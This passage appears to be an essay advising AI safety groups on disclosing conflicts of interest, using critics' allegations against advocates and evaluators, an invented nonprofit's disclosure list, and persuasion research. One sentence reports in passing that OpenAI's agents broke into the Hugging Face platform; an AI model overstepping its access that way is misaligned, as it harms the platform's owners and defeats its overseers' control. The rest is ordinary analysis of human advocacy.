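Jacobin's other arguments weaken the warnings less. It calls AI safety one of the least neglected problems in history and notes that Anthropic opened its public offering at around $1.5 trillion. Investors are paying that price for AI products, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on safety. Jacobin also says that nobody has a robust technical plan for making AI safe. If that's true, it is a reason to doubt that the grants are working, but it also means the danger is greater.

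A group should list its coordination with other groups separately, since critics may raise it. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists used political action committees, charities and research groups in a planned effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. Advocacy groups of every kind plan campaigns together, and planning doesn't make a claim false, but an audience that hears four groups say the same thing in one week may take it for coincidence. A group should therefore record which statements it planned with others, who drafted them and which public relations firms it shares with other groups.

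### Commercial stakes

Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argues that AI companies use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. An employee with shares in such a company should therefore list them.

Critics also find commercial stakes among people who have never worked for an AI company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes this argument carefully about SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies. It reports that SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and is an observer on the company's board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method, and SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

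*Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly. But it objects that if an early investor in a drug company funded the institute evaluating the drug, and a company employee advised on the method, the law would require disclosure however harsh the evaluation was. This is a good objection, because a reader who sees only the published ratings can't tell whether they would have been harsher with a different funder.

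Bass (2026) makes a much broader version of this charge in a post on X. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, holds Anthropic stock that by Bass's figures grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Good Ventures also funds much of AI safety, including, Bass says, METR and a center that supports journalism about AI. Bass concludes that these groups need Anthropic to succeed, and that as Anthropic gets richer, there is more money for warnings about AI, however large or small the danger is.

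Part of this is plausible. If donors' wealth comes from AI shares, the budget for warnings will grow when AI companies do well, and Berger's projection of $40 billion a year depends on those companies doing well. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on how much those companies are worth.

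But it isn't clear that the funder's shares would push a speaker to warn about AI. Bass assumes that alarm makes AI look powerful and raises the share price. Alarm could also lead to a slowdown, which would probably lower the price, and Forlini reports that the Trump administration worried a slowdown could sink the stock market. Shares in Anthropic give a funder a reason to prefer good news about Anthropic, so a listener should be more suspicious when a group with that funder calls a model safe than when it calls one dangerous.

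The number of steps between a speaker and the money also matters. An employee who owns shares profits directly when they rise. A group whose funder owns shares might get a bigger grant if the funder sells some and decides to spend the money on that group. Bass treats these as the same by putting the evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll". A speaker's list should give each step, since a listener may consider two steps trivial in one case and serious in another.

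Some people stand to gain from the rule they recommend. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects from the right that the people who define the danger are also the proposed referees. An evaluator who tells a legislature to require outside evaluation is recommending more work for evaluators. Doctors who recommend vaccination have the same kind of stake, and they may well be right. This kind of stake is easy to miss because grant databases don't list it.

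### Three questions to ask about each item

After making the list, the speaker should check whether each item is true, whether a critic could find it, and whether knowing it would change how much weight a fair listener gives the warning.

Checking whether an item is true means finding the document that records it. A speaker usually has the grant letter or employment contract, while critics have only partial information. Goertzel, for instance, knew of Coxon's scholarship only through the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy. False allegations should go on the list too, next to whatever true fact they resemble. Someone who says that a company pays a nonprofit may have seen that the company once paid for two plane tickets.

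The speaker should assume that critics can find most things with a written record. Foundations publish their grants, and groups list their advisers on their websites. Deleting an old page may not help, because somebody may have copied it and the deletion itself looks bad. Searching also takes few resources. Goertzel's son started the inquiry into Coxon's past, and Johnston sorted more than 10,000 tweets within a few weeks. Private arrangements are harder to find, but colleagues and publicists talk to reporters.

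The last question is the hardest to answer honestly, because the speaker is the wrong person to judge. A fact matters if it would make this speaker more likely to give the warning when there was no danger, or less likely to give it when there was. By this test, a salary from a campaign for AI regulation clearly matters. A chief executive's views on open borders, which the Foundation for Freedom Online holds against METR, don't matter, at least as far as the danger is concerned. It's worth having someone who dislikes the organization, or at least doesn't work there, answer this question for every item.

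If a possible criticism is true and matters, the speaker has a duty to disclose it. If it is true but doesn't matter, the decision rule is enough to settle whether to mention it. If it is false, the speaker probably shouldn't bring it up, but should have the document that disproves it ready.

### What Coxon disclosed and what others raised

Coxon addressed the most obvious suspicion in his resignation post, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and telling readers that he was leaving the industry altogether. The next day he said, as quoted in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' stock vests only after six.

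Coxon was sensible to disclose giving up equity, but this isn't stealing thunder, because giving it up is to his credit. More awkwardly, he still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to the same article. Mills doesn't make clear whether Coxon volunteered this or was asked about it, and gives no amount.

Coxon's OpenAI equity is relevant, although it's hard to say which way it would bias him. If warnings make AI look powerful and so raise valuations, as the cynics think, he still stood to gain from a rise in OpenAI's valuation. If warnings bring regulation, he stood to lose money. If they hurt only Anthropic, OpenAI might benefit, but Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which makes that motive unlikely. He could have dealt with most of the suspicion by saying roughly how much the equity was worth, or by promising to sell it or give it away.

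Goertzel raised Coxon's EA links, the scholarship and the London fellowship at Newspeak House, which calls itself a college of political technology, in a post on September 15. Mills's interview six days earlier doesn't mention EA. Coxon seems not to have mentioned either link in public before Goertzel's post, or to have replied to it since.

Goertzel complained that Coxon's past was "not how he presented himself". By Goertzel's own account, Coxon did tell TIME that he was inspired by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, and that he hoped to do similar work. A reader of that interview would know that Coxon planned to become an advocate, but not that he might already have had support from people who share his worry.

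The fellowship is easier to check than the scholarship, which still has no public record. If both links are real, a fair listener would want to know about them, but they weaken Coxon's argument less than Goertzel implies. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what competition would make it do later. Readers can judge that argument without knowing when he first believed it.

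Goertzel notes that Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the scholarship program, was an early investor in Anthropic. But Coxon publicly accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so the links don't suggest that he was working to benefit an investor. If the scholarship influenced him, it was probably through the ideas and people he met rather than the donor's financial interest.

The most damaging allegation is that a public relations firm was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had reportedly insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organization. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) reported this on September 24 and identified the firm as DEY., which represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source also said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, another prominent figure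 in AI safety, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. The sources are anonymous.

Coxon could hardly have managed all the interview requests alone, and few listeners would mind if he hired help. It would matter more if the firm had planned the announcement with him. Pirate Wires doesn't date Coxon's denial or the firm's involvement, so the denial may have been true when he made it. But if he denied a connection that existed at the time, the denial is worse than the connection, and it gives critics a reason to doubt everything else he said. A speaker who has had help with publicity should list it before answering any question about who is behind the warning.

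### A sample list

The Fernhill Institute is an invented nonprofit with twelve staff and a yearly budget of $3 million. It studies AI accidents and wants Congress to require outside audits of the most capable models. To list its possible conflicts of interest, the institute had each employee fill in a form alone. Then one of the director's friends, who thinks AI risk is exaggerated, spent an afternoon searching for anything the forms had missed.

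| Item | Kind | Is it true? | Can a critic find it? | Would a fair listener weigh the warning differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foundation that campaigns for AI regulation gives $1.8 million a year, 60 percent of the budget | Money | Yes | Yes, on the foundation's website | Yes, since Fernhill might close without it |
| Fernhill has applied for $1 million from a donor who got rich on AI shares | Money | Yes | Only through a leak | Yes |
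| The main foundation owns shares in an AI company | Commercial stake | Yes, amount unknown | Yes, in its tax filings | Yes, especially when Fernhill says something good about that company |
| Fernhill sells audits and would get more work under the law it proposes | Commercial stake | Yes | Yes, on its own price list | Yes, for the proposal; less for the accident studies |
| The policy lead kept $90,000 of shares from a job at an AI company | Commercial stake | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
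| The director ran a student EA group in 2017 | Community tie | Yes | Yes, on an archived page | Somewhat, because the worry came before the research |
| Five of the twelve staff had fellowships from the main foundation | Community tie | Yes | Yes, in their online résumés | Somewhat |
| A firm that also works for three similar groups books the director's interviews | Community tie | Yes | Yes, if a reporter asks around | A little, and much more if Fernhill denied it |
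| The director gave $500 to a political party | Community tie | Yes | Yes, in public records | Not about the danger; a little about the regulation |
| "An AI company pays Fernhill" | Commercial stake | No; it paid $2,400 for two staff to attend a workshop | Yes, somebody has already posted it | Hardly, once they know the amount |

The friend's search found only the workshop and the archived page. The policy lead's shares and the pending application came from the forms, and critics would be unlikely to find either soon. Fernhill would stay quiet about both if it followed the decision rule, but it should disclose them, because a senator deciding whether to rely on the policy lead's testimony would want to know about the shares, and also about the application if the new donor's company would have to undergo the audits.

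## Wording the disclosure

Fernhill now has to turn its list into a few sentences for the website and the director's next hearing. Researchers have tested several of the choices this involves, including how much detail to give and whether to explain why it is disclosing. Most of them tested admissions of wrongdoing or error by a speaker unknown to the participants. Taking a grant isn't wrongdoing, so the results may only partly apply.

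No single phrase is likely to make a large difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool many experiments), covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. Each meta-analysis examined one choice in writing a persuasive message, such as whether to use humor or name a source. The typical gain from the better choice was a correlation of about .10, which means that if half of all listeners accept a message, about 55 in 100 accept the better version and about 45 in 100 accept the other. Results also varied so much that, for 28 of the 30 choices, a new experiment could plausibly find an effect in either direction.

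### Explaining why, or how

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues varied what their politician said about the prohibited donation. In one version he only disclosed it. In another he added that he was telling people because he didn't want to break the public's trust and thought dishonesty was unjust. In a third he said he and his team had found the donation through an extensive investigation. Some students read both explanations, and others learned of the donation from the oversight committee instead. He had returned the money in every version. About 40 students read each one and rated him from 1 to 9.

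| How students learned of the donation | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee revealed it | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Politician revealed it | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Politician revealed it and said why | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Politician revealed it and said how he found it | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Politician revealed it and said both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

Disclosing first raised students' trust in the politician by about one point, and adding either explanation raised it by nearly one more. His trust rating passed 5, the middle of the scale, only when he explained himself. Students who read both explanations trusted him no more than students who read one.

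Each version had so few readers that luck could explain much of these gains. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues therefore pooled this experiment with five others they had run, not all of which had shown a reliable benefit from each explanation. The six experiments included 1,573 students in Canada and Spain, some of whom read about a doctor whose poor care after surgery had harmed a patient. In the pooled data, either explanation still made the speaker seem more trustworthy and slightly more credible than a bare admission did. Neither made him seem more expert, although going first did. Giving both explanations lowered trust a little compared with giving one, but only two of the experiments included that version, and the difference was barely reliable (p = .043).

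The size of the pooled gain is less clear, because one printed number looks wrong. The paper gives the same effect on trust, r = .13, for going first and for each explanation, and Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues conclude that an explanation roughly doubles the benefit of going first. But the test statistic t, which compares a difference with the variation that chance would produce, is 6.97 for going first and only about 3.6 for each explanation. The usual formula for converting t into r is

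r = √(t² / (t² + df)),

where df is 1,542, close to the number of participants. It gives .17 for going first and .09 for each explanation. Most of the paper's other pooled effects are about three quarters of what this formula gives, so the researchers probably used a different conversion, but theirs would also put an explanation at about .07 against .13. An explanation therefore seems to add about half as much trust as going first did.

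Students' ratings of how carefully the politician had thought about the morality of the case suggest why a second explanation added nothing. They gave him 4.93 for the bare admission, 6.28 when he said why he was speaking and 6.46 when he said how he had found the donation. If both explanations made him look conscientious, someone who had heard one would learn little from the other.

Both explanations also flattered the politician. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that a true explanation may be unflattering, for example if a politician speaks up only because a junior employee has threatened to. They also suggest that an explanation can stand in for details the speaker doesn't have yet, which would help a researcher who can't remember how much an old scholarship paid. They didn't test this, since the politician gave the same amount of detail about the donation every time.

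### How much detail to give

Some politicians confess in general terms. George W. Bush admitted only to past problems with drinking before reporters learned of his drunk driving conviction. Bill Clinton said he had caused pain in his marriage. Nguyen and colleagues use both examples in *Stealing thunder* and point out that this approach is attractive because the speaker appears candid while keeping the details private.

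Four experiments suggest that vague confessions don't work well. The researchers compared vague, moderately specific and highly specific confessions with a third party's revelation, and in one experiment they also varied how serious the offense was. The most specific confessions protected the speaker best. Vague and moderately specific ones only weakly protected the speaker's reputation for honesty, and the researchers couldn't detect that they protected people's overall opinion of the speaker.

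This may be because listeners find a vague speaker evasive. Withheld details may also seem more important, as commodity theory predicts. And if a group says only that it receives "philanthropic support", it has admitted to a conflict, but a critic can still reveal the funder's name, the amount and the share of the budget.

General research on persuasion also favors being specific. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, reports that messages with a detailed recommendation persuaded people more than messages with a general one (r = .10 across 18 studies). Naming the sources of information also helped (r = .07 across 13 studies), although those sources were mostly good ones. A group that publishes its grant agreement next to its funding statement similarly lets readers check the amount themselves.

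The experiments tested adding detail about one damaging fact, not long lists, so they aren't evidence that a group should list everything. If Fernhill put its $1.8 million grant between a $2,400 workshop payment and a $500 political donation, readers could easily miss the grant, and a critic could fairly accuse Fernhill of hiding it.

### Admitting a mistake in the work

People who warn about a danger sometimes have errors as well as funders to disclose. In a blog post, Glessmer (2024) describes an experiment by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2016) in which people read a science blogger who made a bold claim and then backtracked. Admitting the flaw made the blogger seem less expert to readers, but they rated the blogger's integrity and goodwill more highly.

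The blogger who disclosed seemed less expert than one who admitted nothing. This need not conflict with the politician seeming more expert when he spoke first, because he was being compared with a politician exposed by a committee.

Other research is more encouraging. In five studies with 2,034 participants, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues found that people placed more trust in scientists who seemed open to being wrong (*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, 2024). The psychologist Adam Fetterman, whose team ran five experiments on scientists who admit that a finding was wrong, says in the University of Houston's *Common* (2026) that such admissions can improve how people see them. So a forecaster who made a badly wrong forecast two years ago probably gains trust by mentioning it. The loss of perceived expertise will matter most to an audience that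 can't follow the technical argument and relies on the forecaster's competence instead.

Listeners learn something different from an admission about the work than from one about money. If a forecaster says "our 2024 estimate was too high," listeners have reason to expect errors in one direction and can adjust for them. But someone who volunteers a small old error while leaving out a large current grant is using the admission to hide the grant.

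### Stating values

Groups often describe their values along with their funding, as in "we are supported by people who care about humanity's future". Some philosophers of science think researchers should state their values so that audiences can see what may have influenced them. Others think this would make researchers look biased.

Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested the question with a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who had studied whether the plastics chemical BPA harms people. The 494 Americans in their first experiment saw the final slide of Spence's talk, which concluded either that BPA causes harm or that it doesn't. Spence also said on some slides that economic growth should be a top national priority, and on others that public health should be.

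On a seven-point scale, trust in Spence was 0.89 points lower when the slide favored economic growth than when it mentioned no values, and 0.46 points lower when it favored public health. Even people who put public health first themselves trusted a scientist 0.92 points less for stating that priority and then finding harm. Someone who tells a sympathetic audience "I care about safety" and then warns of a danger is in a similar position. When the scientist stated the same priority but found no harm, the drop was small and not reliable. Similarly, in Wood's experiment, a speaker was less persuasive when he said what his background predicted.

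In the second experiment, with 482 people, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation of BPA instead of assessing the science. The public health statement had no reliable effect on trust overall. People who cared most about public health had about as much trust in a scientist who shared that priority and asked for stronger regulation as in one who mentioned no values. Listeners may accept that a policy recommendation depends on values and object only when values seem to have influenced a finding. But some of these comparisons involved fewer than a hundred people, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

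Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 people and mostly failed to find the penalty. When they analyzed both datasets the same way, stating values lowered trust in Spence by 0.52 points in the original data and 0.12 in theirs, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04. That range excludes a penalty as large as the original, so a small sample alone doesn't explain the difference. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic got people used to scientists talking about public health. They also used a somewhat different trust questionnaire and recruited people through a different website, so the pandemic is only one possible reason.

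In the replication, trust depended on which value Spence stated. Spence scored about 5.3 when favoring public health, about 4.6 when favoring economic growth, and 5.05 when mentioning neither. Stating a popular value might therefore help a little, though Hicks and Lobato didn't test that comparison and Elliott and colleagues never found a gain. Spence's conclusion mattered more than any statement of values. People rated Spence a full point more trustworthy for finding harm than for finding none, which should reassure people who give warnings, at least about chemicals.

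Stating values may be harder on AI than on BPA. Few people have strong political feelings about BPA, and liberals outnumbered conservatives in the replication by more than two to one. Hicks and Lobato think that stating values could still damage trust on a polarized subject like climate change. When critics already connect AI safety with the "woke left", a statement of values may lead half the audience to think the speaker is on the other side.

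There is little evidence on how to mention politics itself. *The effects of self-disclosure and gender on a climate scientist's credibility* (2024) reports an experiment in which 734 people read a climate scientist's social media posts. They liked the scientist more when some posts revealed personal details than when some revealed political ones. Every version included one or the other, so the experiment can't show whether revealing political details was worse than revealing nothing.

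A funding statement is mostly about facts, so it seems best to leave values out. They fit better in a policy proposal, where readers need to know what the group is trying to protect.

### Answering the weakness

Researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions points against itself, and refutational if it also answers them. O'Keefe summarizes his 1999 meta-analysis, which compared two-sided messages with one-sided messages that left out the opposing points. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answered the objections they raised (r = .08 across 42 studies) and less persuasive when they didn't (r = −.05 across 65 studies). In the terms used earlier, refutational messages would get roughly 54 acceptances in 100, against 46 for one-sided messages, while those that left objections unanswered would get 47 or 48, against 52 or 53.

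O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled messages that answer an objection with messages that merely mention one. The average effect across all 107 studies was −.002, which makes it look as though admitting weaknesses makes no difference. On subjects other than consumer advertising, the 1999 analysis also found that answering an objection made the speaker more credible, while merely mentioning one left credibility about the same.

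It isn't always clear what counts as answering an objection. Stanchi describes two clear kinds of answer, denying that the objection is true and arguing that it doesn't matter to the question at hand. She also describes an advertisement that conceded buyers might dislike a toothpaste's color but promised they would love its taste. Researchers disagreed about whether this was an answer. The advertisement did better than a one-sided version, but a similar one for another toothpaste did worse, so pointing to an unrelated strength is an unreliable way to deal with a weakness. An AI safety group would be doing this if it wrote "we do take money from a foundation, but our staff are some of the best in the field".

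A conflict of interest doesn't weaken evidence that readers can check, so a group can answer doubts about its motives by showing which parts of its argument don't depend on trusting it. This is better than saying "Our funders have no influence over our findings," which readers will believe only if they already trust the group.

This goes beyond the evidence, since the studies O'Keefe pooled were mainly about arguments against a position, not funding sources. It also has to be reconciled with the vehicular homicide trial, in which adding an excuse to the admission didn't help. Jurors had only the defendant's word for that excuse, whereas readers can check a link to public records, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

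Stanchi thinks a lawyer with only a weak reply to a bad fact may do better not to mention it, and O'Keefe's figures support that as a matter of persuasion. Someone with a duty to disclose can't follow this advice. They should state the fact plainly and accept a small loss of persuasiveness, because a weak answer gives critics something else to attack.

The placement of the answer matters too. In the research Stanchi reviews, messages that mixed replies to objections with supporting arguments were the most persuasive, and messages that opened with all their replies were less so. Results were inconsistent for messages that put all the supporting arguments first. Some trial lawyers recommend hiding a weakness in the middle of a client's testimony, where jurors will give it less attention. A group that wants credit for candor can't use that method, but it can put each disclosure next to the claim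 it affects.

### Rewriting Fernhill's statement

Suppose that Fernhill's website currently has this paragraph:

> The Fernhill Institute is grateful for the support of foundations and individuals who share our commitment to a safe future. Our supporters have no influence over our findings. In the interest of full disclosure, some of our staff have links to the wider AI safety community.

All of it may be true, but it leaves out who pays Fernhill, how much, and what the links are. The table lists the changes in order, and its middle column, read from top to bottom, is the new statement. The Larkspur Foundation and Ana Marsh are invented names for the main funder and the possible new donor.

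| Old wording | New wording | What the change rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "grateful for the support of foundations and individuals" | "The Larkspur Foundation gives us $1.8 million a year, which is 60 percent of our budget." | Evidence: the most specific confessions worked best in *Stealing thunder* |
| "who share our commitment to a safe future" | Deleted | Judgment: the two studies of stated values disagree |
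| Nothing | "Larkspur also campaigns for AI regulation and owns shares in an AI company." | Judgment: without this, readers can't tell why the grant matters |
| "Our supporters have no influence over our findings." | "Larkspur doesn't see our accident reports before we publish them. We link to the public record of every accident, so you can check our work." | Evidence that answering an objection helps; judgment that this is the right answer |
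| Nothing | "We sell audits, so we would earn more under the law we are proposing." | Judgment: a duty to the reader, whatever the effect on persuasion |
| "In the interest of full disclosure" | Deleted | Judgment: it draws attention to the tactic |
| "some of our staff have links to the wider AI safety community" | "Five of our twelve staff have had Larkspur fellowships, and our director ran a student effective altruism group in 2017." | Evidence: again, the experiments on detail |
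| Nothing | "Our policy lead owns $90,000 of shares in an AI company where she used to work. We have also asked Ana Marsh, who made her money from AI shares, for $1 million." | Judgment: critics probably wouldn't find either, but readers would want to know |
| Nothing | "Each of our staff filled in a form to help us make this list. A friend of our director who thinks AI risk is exaggerated then looked for anything we had missed." | Evidence: saying how one found the problem raised trust in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiments; judgment that this carries over to grants |

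Even the rows marked as evidence go beyond what was tested, since no experiment here used a nonprofit's funding page. The last row stretches the evidence most, because the politician's investigation uncovered something he apparently hadn't known about, while Fernhill has always known who pays its salaries. Its search did turn up an archived page about the director's student group, so the explanation is at least honest. Fernhill should also say that the person who searched is a friend of the director. If it called him an independent critic, somebody would eventually find out about the friendship, and Fernhill would look careless.

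Fernhill could instead have explained why it was disclosing, perhaps with "we think you should know this before deciding how far to rely on us". It shouldn't use both explanations, because the second one added nothing in the experiments and takes up space. It should also avoid words like "admit" and "confess", which suggest there is something wrong with taking a grant.

The sentence about audits is the only one in the new statement that discloses a serious conflict without answering it. Better wording can't fix this, because Fernhill would profit from the law. If its board agreed not to bid for the audits required by the law for the first five years, the statement could include that promise. If the board refuses, Fernhill should leave the sentence as it is, because softer wording, such as "we have practical experience of audits", would present the conflict as a strength.

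Fernhill left out of the statement three items that were on its list. The director's $500 political donation is too minor to include, and the workshop payment needs mentioning only if someone repeats the claim that an AI company pays Fernhill. The case for leaving out the publicity firm that books the director's interviews is less clear. The firm matters little to readers of the accident reports, but a journalist about to interview the director should hear about it.

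The director can't recite all of this at a hearing. In twenty seconds she could say: "Sixty percent of our budget comes from a foundation that campaigns for AI regulation, and we sell the kind of audit I'm recommending. The accident records are public, and your staff can check them without us." This keeps the amount, the two conflicts that matter most to a legislator and Fernhill's one answer to them. Which details to keep is a matter of judgment. She should say it just before she recommends audits, so that the senators know about her stake while they judge the proposal.

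## When disclosing a conflict of interest lowers trust

Fernhill's director should expect some senators to trust her less after her 20-second disclosure. Researchers studying doctors and financial advisers have often found that people become warier of an adviser who reveals a conflict of interest. This seems to contradict the trial studies, in which people who volunteered bad news looked more credible.

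Both findings can be true. Experiments on stealing thunder usually compare disclosing something yourself with having someone else expose it, while experiments on conflicts of interest usually compare an adviser who discloses a conflict with one who says nothing and is never caught.

In Kotowski's study, a job applicant who admitted an old theft unprompted was rated 0.79 points less credible than one who stayed silent about it, but 0.43 points more credible than one whose theft was exposed.

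The kind of fact disclosed also matters. Many of the embarrassing facts in the trial studies were in the past, like the defendant's earlier convictions, and the politician in Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' experiment had already returned the prohibited donation. But a commission gives an adviser a reason to slant the advice the listener is hearing, and disclosing the commission doesn't remove that reason.

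Disclosing a conflict of interest can lower trust in an adviser even if the advice is good. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, call this loss a disclosure penalty. It's unfair to an adviser who would have said the same thing without the commission, but listeners can't know that. The "altruistic signal" in their title is the opposite case, in which the adviser recommends something against her disclosed interest. If Fernhill, which sells audits, told Congress to exempt small companies from audits, its disclosure would probably make the recommendation more convincing.

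Disclosure doesn't always do worse than silence. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson found in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018) that bloggers who disclosed a conflict could seem more expert and so be more persuasive. The effect shrank when readers stopped to think about the disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy cite a 2019 study in which telling patients about their physicians' industry ties didn't change the patients' trust.

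### How disclosure can change the advice

The experiments described so far measure what listeners think of the speaker. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, also looked at what the speaker does after disclosing. They showed students jars of coins, briefly and from a distance, and paid them for guessing the value accurately. Each student got advice from another student who had examined the jars up close.

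Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if the guess was high, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclosed to only some of the guessers. The table gives approximate averages.

| What earned the adviser more money | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.50 | $14 |
| A high guess, and the guesser didn't know | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, and the guesser knew | $24 | $18 |

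Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, so these guessers still made the highest guesses.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons why the advisers exaggerated. The advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the other person had been warned, and they wanted to make up for the discount they expected. Someone who warns about AI could easily do the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe but expects listeners to halve her number because of who funds her. If she says 20 percent, listeners who halve it will arrive at her real estimate, but those who ignore the disclosure will believe a number twice as high.

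As a precaution, the speaker can write down her estimate, and how sure she is of it, before she drafts the disclosure. A colleague can then check that the public version hasn't become more alarming. Nobody seems to have tested this with people who warn about risks, but it takes almost no effort.

Unlike the students in the coin experiment, a forecaster has a reputation to protect, but this may help less than one would hope. Deck and Tracy ran a similar experiment with coin jars in which advisers did have reputations, and they still conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse. They add that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

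Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments in which disclosure helps listeners often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Bias in medicine is mostly unintentional, and they think a conflict stays dangerous even after the doctor discloses it.

People who warn about AI are more like the doctors. Critics usually suspect someone from the EA movement of knowledge bias, not dishonesty. A senator who takes the director's disclosure as a warning that she might lie will look at her, decide that she is honest, and relax without considering whether her knowledge is biased.

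### Pressure to go along with the advice

Listeners may also follow advice that they don't trust. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest. In some, participants chose between two lotteries, and the adviser earned more if they picked the worse one. Disclosure lowered participants' trust in the advice but could also make them feel more pressure to take it. Once they knew that the adviser stood to gain, turning the advice down was like refusing the adviser a favor.

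*Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by the same three researchers, describes another source of pressure, the worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation of bias. People worried about this whether the conflict was large or small and whether the adviser's disclosure was voluntary or required by law. They worried less when the disclosure came from an outside source.

Like the trial studies, that last result compares disclosure by the speaker with disclosure by someone else. Sah and colleagues' work suggests that in some settings, part of the advantage of going first could come from the listener's awkwardness. This is unlikely to explain verdicts, since jurors deliberate in private. It is more plausible when a researcher tells a legislator's aide in person, "I should tell you that my job depends on this."

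*The Burden of Disclosure* also reports that the pressure fell when participants could decide in private or change their minds later. For Fernhill, this means the director should send her disclosure to the aide in writing before they meet, or ask the committee's staff to circulate it, and shouldn't ask for a commitment at the meeting. She still gets credit for supplying the facts, and the aide doesn't have to react to them in front of her.

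A television audience feels none of this, because viewers can ignore a guest without offending anybody.

### Whether stealing thunder is fair to the audience

If listeners make less of a grant when the speaker mentions it first, as Dolnik and colleagues' jurors did with damaging evidence, they may dismiss a conflict they ought to take seriously. Disclosing the conflict would then hide how much it matters. A defense lawyer doesn't mind if jurors give a prior conviction too little weight, but someone who claims to be informing the public should mind if listeners do the same with a conflict of interest.

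The natural reply is that listeners are still better informed than if nobody had told them. In the invented example of the sponsored scientist, a listener who doesn't know about the sponsor puts the danger at 67 percent, and one who knows and weighs it correctly puts it at 27 percent. Suppose a disarming disclosure leaves the listener's estimate at 45 percent. That is 18 points too high, but without the disclosure it would have been 40 points too high.

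But this shows only that disclosure is better than silence. If a critic had revealed the sponsor in the harshest terms, the listener might have ignored the warning and stayed at 20 percent, only 7 points too low. So a hostile critic could leave the audience closer to the truth than a charming speaker would. The critic may never appear, though, or may reach only some of the people who heard the warning.

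The reply also depends on the speaker giving the same warning with or without the disclosure. In the coin experiment, the advisers gave different advice when their conflict was disclosed, and people who knew about the conflict were misled more than people who didn't.

Speakers can answer much of the objection by telling listeners which way the conflict would bias their judgment. Fernhill's director could say, "We'd earn more under this law, so please ask somebody who wouldn't whether audits are worth the cost." Listeners can then correct for the bias, like Birnbaum and Stegner's used-car buyers. She will probably lose some support. If she isn't willing to say it, she is counting on senators to underestimate her conflict, and the objection applies to her.

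### What happened when METR disclosed its ties

METR is a good test case because critics accuse it of being close to both the EA movement and the AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away.

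SE Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure to show how close the two organizations are. METR had written in a report that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges praised METR's "professionalism and candor" but argued that the disclosure understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and by that standard METR employees who deal with Anthropic would probably have to recuse themselves.

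METR's disclosure gave a critic a convenient quotation. It probably revealed little, because people who share a building know who else works there, and under the decision rule a fact so likely to come out is usually worth volunteering. The disclosure also made it hard for SE Gyges to accuse METR of hiding the ties. But the praise for METR's candor didn't soften the criticism. An auditor's duty to be independent has little to do with honesty, so even an honest auditor who is dating the client's finance director has to step aside.

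METR could have been more specific. The sentence SE Gyges quotes leaves out how many staff have these ties and whether they worked on the report. A disclosure such as "two of the nine people who worked on this assessment live with employees of the company" (invented numbers) would be far more informative without naming anyone.

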